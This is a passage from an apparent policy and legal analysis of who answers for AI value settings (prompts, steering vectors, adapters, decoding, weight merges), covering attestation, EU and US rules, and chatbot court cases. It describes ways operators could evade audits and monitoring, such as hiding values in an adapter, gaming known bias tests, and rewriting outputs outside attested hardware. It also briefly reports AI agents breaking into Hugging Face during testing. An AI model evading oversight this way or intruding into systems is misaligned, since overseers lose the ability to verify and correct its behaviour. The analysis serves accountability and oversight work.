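The published text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Updates to the prompt don't apply to businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Willison found that the published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In September 2026, Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published prompt, and Claude replied that the rule came from one of several extra blocks on matters such as memory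 and citations. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's description.

xAI keeps a public collection of xAI prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the bot that replies on X. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison found that a line xAI blamed for them was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public files by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into service.

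Publishing the complete prompt would still reveal only one of the five methods, and would not have revealed the steering vectors behind Claude Fable 5's hidden limits.

### A record that is hard to rewrite

A useful change record contains names, dates, the old and new versions of each setting, and the reason for each change. The names can be available to auditors without being public.

The people who keep a record may have reasons to change it later. Camargo proposes that companies sign each change and store it in a log that reveals tampering. Such logs commonly use hashes, which are short numbers that software computes from files. Changing even one letter of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file.

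Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If a manager at the letting company deletes the entry for the sentence about complaints, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. The manager could hide the deletion by rewriting every later entry, so the company should regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, such as its insurer.

### How attestation works

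An auditor with private access still has to trust that the files on the company's machines are the ones serving tenants. Attestation removes much of that need for trust by providing cryptographic evidence of which running configuration the machine executed. Camargo writes it as

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t).

H is the hash function, θ the weights, and I the rules that alter activations, scores or outputs. S is the sampler's settings (such as temperature), C is the serving code and t is the time. Sign_K means the hardware signs the whole list with a secret key, K. A longer list, which Camargo calls a deployment manifest, adds hashes of the system prompt and of the system that looks up documents for the model. If an operator keeps an adapter separate from the model, the manifest also needs a hash of the adapter.

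In a toy example, the only setting is the steering vector (3, 1) at strength 1, which the company stores as the list 3, 1, 1.

1. The software hashes the settings. The toy hash multiplies each number by its place in the list and adds the results, so it is 1×3 + 2×1 + 3×1 = 8.
2. The hashing happens inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. The environment hashes what it actually loads, so the company can't submit the hash of one file and run another.
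3. The hardware signs the hash with its secret key, here the number 7. It computes 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, here the number 3. Since 2³ = 8, the signature is genuine. The auditor then hashes the settings file that the company handed over and gets 8 as well.

If the company had handed over that file but run the vector at strength 2, the hardware would have signed a hash of 1×3 + 2×1 + 3×2 = 11, and the auditor would have seen the mismatch. Real hashes and keys are so long that nobody can guess the secret key or find a second file with the same hash. A real system also signs the time, so a company can't pass off last month's signature as today's.

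This would show whether the live assistant ran the prompt the company supplied, which the auditor's tests did not settle. But the formula covers the machine's configuration, not the conversation. To connect that configuration to one tenant's reply, the hardware would also have to sign hashes of the full input and the reply. A service that switches adapters between requests, or changes a blend of weights for each user, would need a new signature each time.

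Attestation also fails if the measurement misses something. A company could run a program outside the protected area that rewrites replies before they reach the tenant, or send some tenants to an unmeasured server. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker and read the measured code.

Even perfect attestation can't show that a model's values are acceptable. Camargo points out that proving a policy ran does not prove that it is neutral, fair or lawful. For example, a steering vector that suppresses gas warnings can have a valid signature.

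Camargo gives no cost figures for this proposal. A modern processor can hash a model with 8 billion two-byte weights (16 gigabytes) in about a minute or less when it loads the model, so hashing adds little expense. The main expenses are likely to come from the protected hardware, any loss of speed from running the model inside it, and expert review of the code after each update. If the letting company rents a closed model, only the firm running that model can attest to its weights.

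### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, says that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Code and that xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures meet the Act.

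The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Under point 4 of Measure 7.1, the report must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt".

The Code doesn't specify whose prompt this means, although one model may run with thousands of prompts. Chan, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, argues that the requirement covers the prompts of all the developer's own products that use the model. Chan reasons that the report exists to help the AI Office judge whether the developer's safety measures suit the model's risks, and that a single prompt could mislead the Office. For example, the prompt for Grok 4's chat service had a rule about partisan questions that the version for outside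 software lacked.

On this reading, the requirement generally does not cover customers' prompts, because a developer cannot foresee them before release. The AI Office would therefore never see the letting company's sentence about complaints in a Model Report.

Chan concludes that a developer must include in the report any detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons is too vague if it leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. Developers need to explain only the significant conflicts between principles. OpenAI's Spec has more than 30 principles, so a full account would have to cover hundreds of pairs. This is one researcher's interpretation and doesn't bind the AI Office, but it fits the purpose of the report.

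The reporting requirements cover steering and decoding only indirectly. The report must describe how the developer intends the model to operate, whatever method it uses, and must list all safety mitigations. A steering vector that prevents dangerous answers belongs on that list. One that makes a model friendlier might not appear anywhere in the report, unless the developer regards friendliness as relevant to systemic risk.

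Measure 7.6 requires a dated changelog for the report itself. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens its case that the model is safe, it must update the report before releasing the change. Smaller changes to the model's values can go unreported until the next regular update, which is usually due within six months for the most capable models. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

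The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. The office also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. A firm like the letting company could use that channel to report unexplained changes in its supplier's model.

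Chan suggests that the office check whether a submitted prompt is the one in use by asking the developer, comparing the text with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and requesting documents on how the developer prevents unauthorised edits. Attestation would be much stronger evidence than any of these.

### Responsibility inside the developer

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk:

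- **Oversight** can go to a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risk, and can go to executives such as the head of research, who may delegate parts of it.
- **Support and monitoring** can go to a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** means checking that the arrangements work, and can go to the head of internal audit.

A developer that makes all four appointments as the Code describes is presumed to comply. Separating the risk officer from the product team matters for value settings because a team that wants a more engaging model should not be the only one to judge whether the model has become too agreeable.

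The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist. It also notes that developers must describe the allocation of responsibility in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage severe risks.

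An auditor could learn from such a framework which executive is responsible for the risk of manipulation, but not who approved a particular line in a prompt. Martino Lena (2026) identifies a related gap in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Developers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, but no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what developers choose.

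### What US agencies can ask of vendors

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

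Under that exception, a vendor can comply by disclosing a judgement through its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor did not comply, the vendor pays for removing the model.

Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was issued by Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget. It requires agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model: its acceptable use policy; a summary card for the model, system or data; guidance for users; and a way for users to report biased outputs. None of these has to include a system prompt.

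If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more, including system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Under the memo, a reseller may also have to disclose the controls it added to someone else's model, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation, and filters.

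Fine-tuning includes training an adapter, but the memo doesn't mention steering vectors, reward-weighted decoding or weight interpolation. Its lists are only examples, so an agency could reasonably ask about all three, but a vendor that isn't asked has no clear duty to bring them up. The order's neutrality rule covers all three because it applies to the model's outputs, however the developer shaped them.

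The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a contract clause. On request, contractors must describe system prompts that materially affect the model and explain how any changes to another firm's model should affect its behaviour. They must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, if these are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The clause binds subcontractors at every level, so a firm that supplied only an adapter would have to comply.

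Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The Energy Department's clause partly addresses the first objection by requiring the government to approve the tests, although contractors still run them. The memo's rules do not cover national security systems or a private letting company, and agencies need not apply them to models they obtain under free, open-source licences. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

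### Secrecy, security, gaming and cost

Companies may regard a prompt or a reward model as a trade secret, which is a reason to limit who sees it but not a reason to skip keeping a record. A company can publish a hash of the file today and later show the file only to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since.

Publication could also help attackers. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports industry warnings that criminals could exploit published prompts, but concludes that Anthropic's decision to publish did not significantly increase the threat. Outsiders already extract many prompts, so keeping them secret gives limited protection. The objection is stronger for the exact rules of a filter against weapons advice, which are better shared privately than published.

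Companies could evade a disclosure rule that covers only prompts. The letting company, for example, could publish a harmless prompt and train its dislike of complaints into an adapter. The rule should therefore cover the whole running configuration, as Camargo's manifest does. A company could also tune a model to pass a known bias test, so auditors need some tests that the company hasn't seen.

A small deployer can keep most of the record at little cost. If the letting company's assistant handles 200 messages a day and each full input takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of inputs comes to about 1.5 gigabytes. Protecting tenants' private messages will take more work than storing them. The company could reasonably leave attestation to its supplier, which can spread the cost over many customers. The EU Code similarly lets smaller developers provide less detail in their reports.

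### The least evidence for each method

A published policy or prompt usually carries only a company's name. To find out who wrote a setting, an auditor needs a record that links the tenant's reply to a file, and the file to the people who made and approved it.

| Method | Least evidence that would identify the author |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The full input for the reply, with the source of each layer, and an edit history naming the writer and approver of each passage |
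| Steering vector | The vector and strength in use for the reply, and a record of who chose the source examples and who set the strength |
| Reward-weighted decoding | The reward model's version and supplier, the number of drafts or reward weight in use, and the names of those who chose them |
| Adapter | The adapter in use for the reply, and the training record naming who supplied the examples and who approved the result |
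| Weight interpolation | The hash of the mixed model in use, its parents and proportions, and a record of who made the mix and who put it into service |

The auditor also needs attestation if the company disputes which configuration ran, or if the auditor has reason to think the records are false.

Several of these records may name more than one author. For the 16 drafts, the software firm answers for what its reward model scores highly, and the letting company answers for using that model on questions about boilers. A login may also fail to identify who made a change. If six employees share the password for editing the prompt, the history shows when the sentence about complaints was added and which manager approved it, but not who added it.

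## European Union rules on who becomes responsible after a change

Two European Union laws help determine who answers for a value setting. The AI Act requires companies to take steps such as testing and documentation before anything goes wrong, and lets authorities fine those that fail to. The new product liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation. The two laws have different tests for when someone who changes an AI system takes on its maker's responsibilities, so a company can become responsible under one and not the other. Suppose the letting company in the boiler case rents out flats in Dublin, so that both laws apply.

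### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority.

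The firm that trained the model is the model's provider. The letting company is the provider of the AI system, because it built an assistant on that model and offers it under its own name. It is also a deployer under the Act, because it uses the system in its business. If it had subscribed to a finished assistant sold under a software firm's brand, it would be only a deployer. A tenant who asks the assistant about a boiler at home is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

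### Changes that turn a company into a provider

Article 25 of the Act makes a deployer or other third party take over a provider's duties after certain changes. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment or credit scoring and the AI safety components of some regulated products. Any one of three changes is enough:

- putting one's own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
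- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial here if the original provider did not plan for it in the system's first conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The test does not depend on compute, so one sentence in a prompt could be enough. If the letting company subscribed to the software firm's assistant and instructed it to score applicants' creditworthiness, the company would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The software firm would then stop being the system's provider. Unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it would still have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing.

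The sentence about complaints would not have this effect, because advising tenants is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The assistant is not a safety component of the boiler either, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes from that category systems meant only to assist users. Article 25 therefore does not cover the setting that led to the tenant's injury.

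### The one-third guideline

General-purpose models have separate rules, and for these the European Commission does use compute to decide who counts as a provider. In its answers to common questions, it says that someone who modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of a model only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data.

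The law firm Freshfields describes the underlying test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guideline never applies to the original developer, because its own later changes belong to the same model.

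Suppose a model with 70 billion weights took 5×10²⁵ operations to train. One-third of that is about 1.7×10²⁵. A common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens.

Tuning this model on 10 million tokens therefore takes 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 4×10¹⁸ operations. The table compares this with smaller changes. The comparison is based on the letting company's 1,000 refusal letters averaging 300 tokens each, and on using each letter once in training.

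| Change | Operations | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on 10 million tokens | 4×10¹⁸ | 4 million times |
| Tuning on the 1,000 letters | 1.3×10¹⁷ | 130 million times |
| Averaging the weights of two such models | 2×10¹¹ | 80 trillion times |
| Editing a prompt, steering strength or decoding weight | No training | Never reaches it |

A company would have to tune the model on about 40 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Making a steering vector or a reward model takes some compute, but neither step trains the language model itself.

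### Compute as a measure of changed values

The guideline is reasonable for deciding who should document a model, because compute is easy to estimate and a small firm that tunes a model on its own letters should not have to document training it had no part in. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute, when explaining a related threshold, as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission does not present compute as a measure of values.

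Compute would be a poor measure of how much a change alters a model's behaviour. Merging in an "uncensored" model takes almost no compute, yet it roughly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests. A firm could also use a lot of compute to teach a model mathematics and barely change what it refuses. The guideline may miss changes that matter under its own underlying test, since a short training run that removes a model's refusals could significantly increase systemic risk. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after a change would be more informative, but regulators would first have to agree on which behaviours to test.

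EU lawmakers have recognised elsewhere that settings that take few resources to change affect safety. Regulation 2026/1744 bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its examples of preventive measures include refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls.

It is hard to decide how much training to count when someone merges models. Counting only the averaging of the weights would keep every merge below the threshold, while counting the full training of both parents would put every merge of two large models above it, defeating the Commission's aim of keeping such cases exceptional. A sensible compromise would count only the training each parent received after they split from their shared starting model. Most merges would then stay below the threshold, including those that lose a safety behaviour both parents had. When the original developer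 merges weights, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so an identical file can have a different status depending on who made it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also do not apply to liability law, so a company that stays far below the one-third threshold can still owe an injured tenant compensation.

### Dates now in force

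Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 9 December 2026 | The new product liability rules, for products launched after this date |
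| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A new adapter might count as such a change, but the amended Act does not settle this.

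### What the product liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes effect through national laws, which may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive unless it allows this. Products launched on or before 9 December 2026 stay under a 1985 directive that left some doubt about what counts as a product. A tenants' assistant launched in spring 2026 would normally fall under those older rules. But the new Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one from the moment of the change, so a serious enough change in January 2027 could bring the assistant under the new rules. The rest of this example assumes that the assistant launches in January 2027.

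Software is a product under the new Directive, even if it runs on a remote server and customers pay nothing for it. Liability does not depend on fault, so the tenant does not have to show that anyone was careless or find out who wrote the sentence about complaints.

The letting company might reply that its assistant only supplied information. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover wrong facts in an e-book, for example. The stronger argument is that the assistant is software and produced the dangerous reply by running. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that people can expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. They also state that a manufacturer is liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's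 advice counts as information or as the behaviour of software.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its users. Tenants will foreseeably send messages about gas to an assistant made for them, so they can expect it to mention the danger. A notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes would not by itself make it safe.

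Article 8 makes the manufacturer liable. Manufacturers include anyone who develops a product for their own use, has someone else make it, or puts their name on it, so the letting company is the manufacturer of its assistant. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, which suggests that adapters, reward models and steering vectors qualify. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the tenant can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

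### Control and substantial modification

Under Article 4(5), a product is within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer adds a component or modifies the product, or "authorises or consents to" someone else doing so. The manufacturer also has control as long as it can supply software updates. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers therefore keeps control of the model itself.

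Under Article 11, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after launch. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. If the letting company adds the sentence about complaints three months after launch, it can't escape liability by arguing that the original assistant was safe. Even when a manufacturer has control, it is liable only if its product is defective.

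Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets a threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise a change is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

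Anyone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use commercially, is liable as a manufacturer. This rule matters most if the letting company subscribes to the software firm's finished assistant. If the firm designed the assistant to help tenants report problems, the company's sentence steers it towards discouraging reports and increases the risk that tenants miss a danger. The company would then be liable as a manufacturer, unless the software firm had foreseen or consented to such a change. If the change is not substantial, the company is not liable under the Directive for making it. Tenants who write their own instructions do not become manufacturers, because they are not supplying the assistant to anyone.

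This test gives developers some reason to foresee as few changes as possible, because they can more easily make someone else answer for a change they did not foresee. Article 7 limits this advantage because courts judge a product's safety by its reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the manufacturer included that use in its risk assessment.

### Whether offering a prompt field counts as consent

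A tenant's lawyer could argue that a developer "authorises or consents to" the prompts its customers write. The developer sells the prompt field so that customers can change how the model behaves. It also trains the model to prioritize a customer's instructions over a tenant's.

The developer can cite recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. The developer never saw the sentence about complaints, and its terms of use may forbid instructions that endanger people. But the recital deals with added components and connected services, so a court might not apply it to a prompt that changes the model's behaviour.

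The developer has clearly agreed that customers may write prompts, but showing that it agreed to this particular prompt is much harder. A court could reasonably find that the developer consents to ordinary business instructions, including unhelpful ones about complaints, but not to instructions its terms forbid. The letting company's sentence is an ordinary instruction with a dangerous effect, so the case would be difficult even under that approach.

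The argument that the developer has control over the modification is stronger when the developer offers a tuning service. On a service like Google's, the developer arguably performs the modification itself. It also has the customer's examples and could test the tuned model before serving it to anyone.

A developer that releases open weights has little practical control, because it does not know what the letting company does with its copy and can't remove a steering vector from it. Yet on a literal reading, a licence that lets anyone modify a model authorises those modifications. A court that followed this reading would treat the developer as controlling changes made by thousands of strangers, which is hard to reconcile with recital 18. The developer's ability to publish a corrected version may also count as control, because the Directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control.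 The better reading is probably that control ends when the developer can no longer change the copy in use, but the wording does not guarantee this.

### Getting and using evidence

If a tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible and asks the court to order disclosure, Article 9 requires the defendant to hand over the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. A defendant that hands over a steering vector as a file of 4,000 numbers might therefore have to explain what the vector does.

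The Directive does not set common rules for disclosure by third parties. A tenant who sues only the letting company may therefore have to rely on national law to get the developer's records, which is a reason to sue both. The Directive also requires disclosure only of evidence at the defendant's disposal. A company that never saved its rejected drafts has none to disclose, and the Directive itself imposes no general duty to keep them.

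The tenant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 10, however, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the tenant has shown the defect and the damage is typical of it.

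Another presumption, especially useful in claims about AI systems, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The tenant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The limits of outside testing therefore matter less here than in an audit. The tenant may be unable to tell from chat messages whether a prompt or an adapter caused the missing warning, but can claim against the assistant's manufacturer without knowing. The defendant can still rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

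The tenant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. A tenant who received a friendly reply may not suspect a defect for some time, and the three years would not start until they had reason to suspect one.

### The boiler injury under each method

The letting company is the assistant's manufacturer in every version of the example, and the tenant has a strong claim against it. The method mainly affects who else is liable.

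With a **system prompt**, the other possible defendant is the developer, as the maker of a component. In the example audit, the developer's model gave far fewer warnings under the company's full prompt than a rival's model did. Under Article 7, a better product is not enough to make another defective, but the comparison helps the tenant because it shows that a model can follow the instruction and still warn people. The developer can argue that the defect lies in the design of the assistant, which is a defence for component makers under Article 11. The audit also supports that argument, because the developer's model gave many more warnings without the company's sentence.

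The contractor who built the steering vector may be liable. The company asked for calmer replies, and the contractor chose transcripts that rarely mentioned danger. The contractor could say it followed instructions, but nobody had told it to reduce warnings. It might also argue that nobody knew of such side effects. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the contractor had read, and researchers had already published tests of side effects. The developer of the open-weight model has a good case against liability if the unsteered model gives the warning.

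For **reward-weighted decoding**, the main question is whether the software firm that sold the reward model is responsible. Its product rated calmness as intended, but the firm had trained it on questions about parcels and hotels. Questions about boilers were a foreseeable use if the firm marketed the product to landlords. If it had warned customers not to use the product for safety advice, the firm could more easily blame the assistant's design. There is little sign of a defect in the developer's model, because it put a warning in most of its drafts.

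The **adapter** trained on refusal letters leads the assistant to say that it can't send an engineer. The training service made this component from data the company chose. The service can argue that the company's instructions caused the defect, and that it had no way to know staff granted requests by telephone. If the company had used the developer's own tuning service, the developer might be in the same position as the training service, and might find it harder to claim that the change was outside its control.

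With **weight interpolation**, the tenant may be able to claim only from the letting company. If the publisher of the complaints-desk model shared it as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to the publisher, and the company is responsible for the component it used. A company that modifies someone else's product can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not change. That defence would be hard to use here, because averaging can change every weight in the model.

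When several parties are liable, Article 12 lets the tenant claim the full amount from any of them. If a court awards €60,000 against both the letting company and the software firm, the tenant can collect all of it from the company, which can then seek a share from the firm under national law. A contract between the two can't reduce the tenant's claim. A court may reduce the award if the tenant was also at fault, for example by ignoring a carbon monoxide alarm.

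### Losses the Directive leaves out

The Directive gives people a right to compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use only for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Many harms from value settings fall outside this list. If the assistant talks a tenant out of reclaiming a €900 deposit, the loss is purely financial and the Directive gives no right to recover it.

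Biased treatment or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim either. An assistant might explain the complaints procedure to tenants with Irish names but not to others. Unless the omission causes a covered injury or loss, the tenants who weren't told would need to use discrimination law. National rules on contracts and negligence still apply, but a claimant may have to prove fault under them.

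The exception for non-commercial open-source software protects volunteers and researchers who share their work freely. However, if a company that used their model cannot pay, the people harmed may go uncompensated. Countries may set up compensation funds for such cases, but the Directive does not require them to.

### The dispute over new liability rules

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the harmful output. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

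Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI.

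Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the July amendments, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that she objected to calls for more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the liability directive but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position a week earlier. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

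The new Directive already treats software that injures someone much like a charger that does, so the charger comparison is a weak argument for another law. The case for new rules is stronger for harms the Directive leaves out. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares's publication that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. A tenant who lost a deposit, for example, would still have to prove fault and causation under national law. The withdrawn proposal might have made that easier where national law allowed such a claim.

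The product liability Directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. Stanciuc mentions an incident in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

Kokalari's concern about competition has some merit, since small firms are less able to afford lawyers and insurance. But liability rules would bind American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe as well as European ones. Axel Voss, a German conservative, included liability requirements in a proposal for an international AI inspection system, so the dispute does not follow party lines exactly. National governments would still have to agree to a new directive, and their reluctance helped to end the last one.

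## Court cases, United States law and contracts

No court has yet applied the European Union's new product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026. Courts that have ruled on chatbots used older law on careless statements, defamation and defective products. In the three best-known cases, no court traced a harmful reply to a prompt, an adapter or any other method of setting the model's values.

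### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

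In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of its website.

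The tribunal did not ask which part of the system caused the wrong answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the fault could have been in a written script or a language model. Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless, and the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the page it linked to was enough. The airline never explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another.

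Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada was the only defendant, so the tribunal did not consider whether a supplier should share the cost. The case is still useful to a tenant whose assistant talks them out of reclaiming a deposit, because Moffatt's loss was also purely financial. The EU Directive does not cover purely financial losses, but a claim for a careless statement might.

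### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above Google's ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated firms. The first source it cited, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

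The publisher and its parent company sued. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court refused Google that protection because it considered the overviews Google's own content, with their own wording and structure and claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The plaintiffs also had nobody else to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the false claims.

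The court compared the overview with the linked pages and found that the AI had invented the connection, but it did not look inside the AI for the cause. It held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. A letting company that builds an assistant on another firm's model also introduces the assistant and offers it to users, but it is not the only party able to influence the algorithms. The ruling is therefore weaker support for holding the letting company responsible.

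Google also argued that the case was over because an update had removed the text. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, this argument failed because Google had given no binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the claims again. A company that deletes a harmful sentence from its prompt could face the same objection.

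The ruling is an interim order about damage to reputation, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June. It ruled that Google was not using a perfume maker's trademarks when AI Overviews pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, reports that the Berlin court decided this partly because it saw no evidence that Google was steering users towards particular sellers. A prompt or a reward model that favoured certain sellers would have been such evidence.

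### Garcia v. Character Technologies

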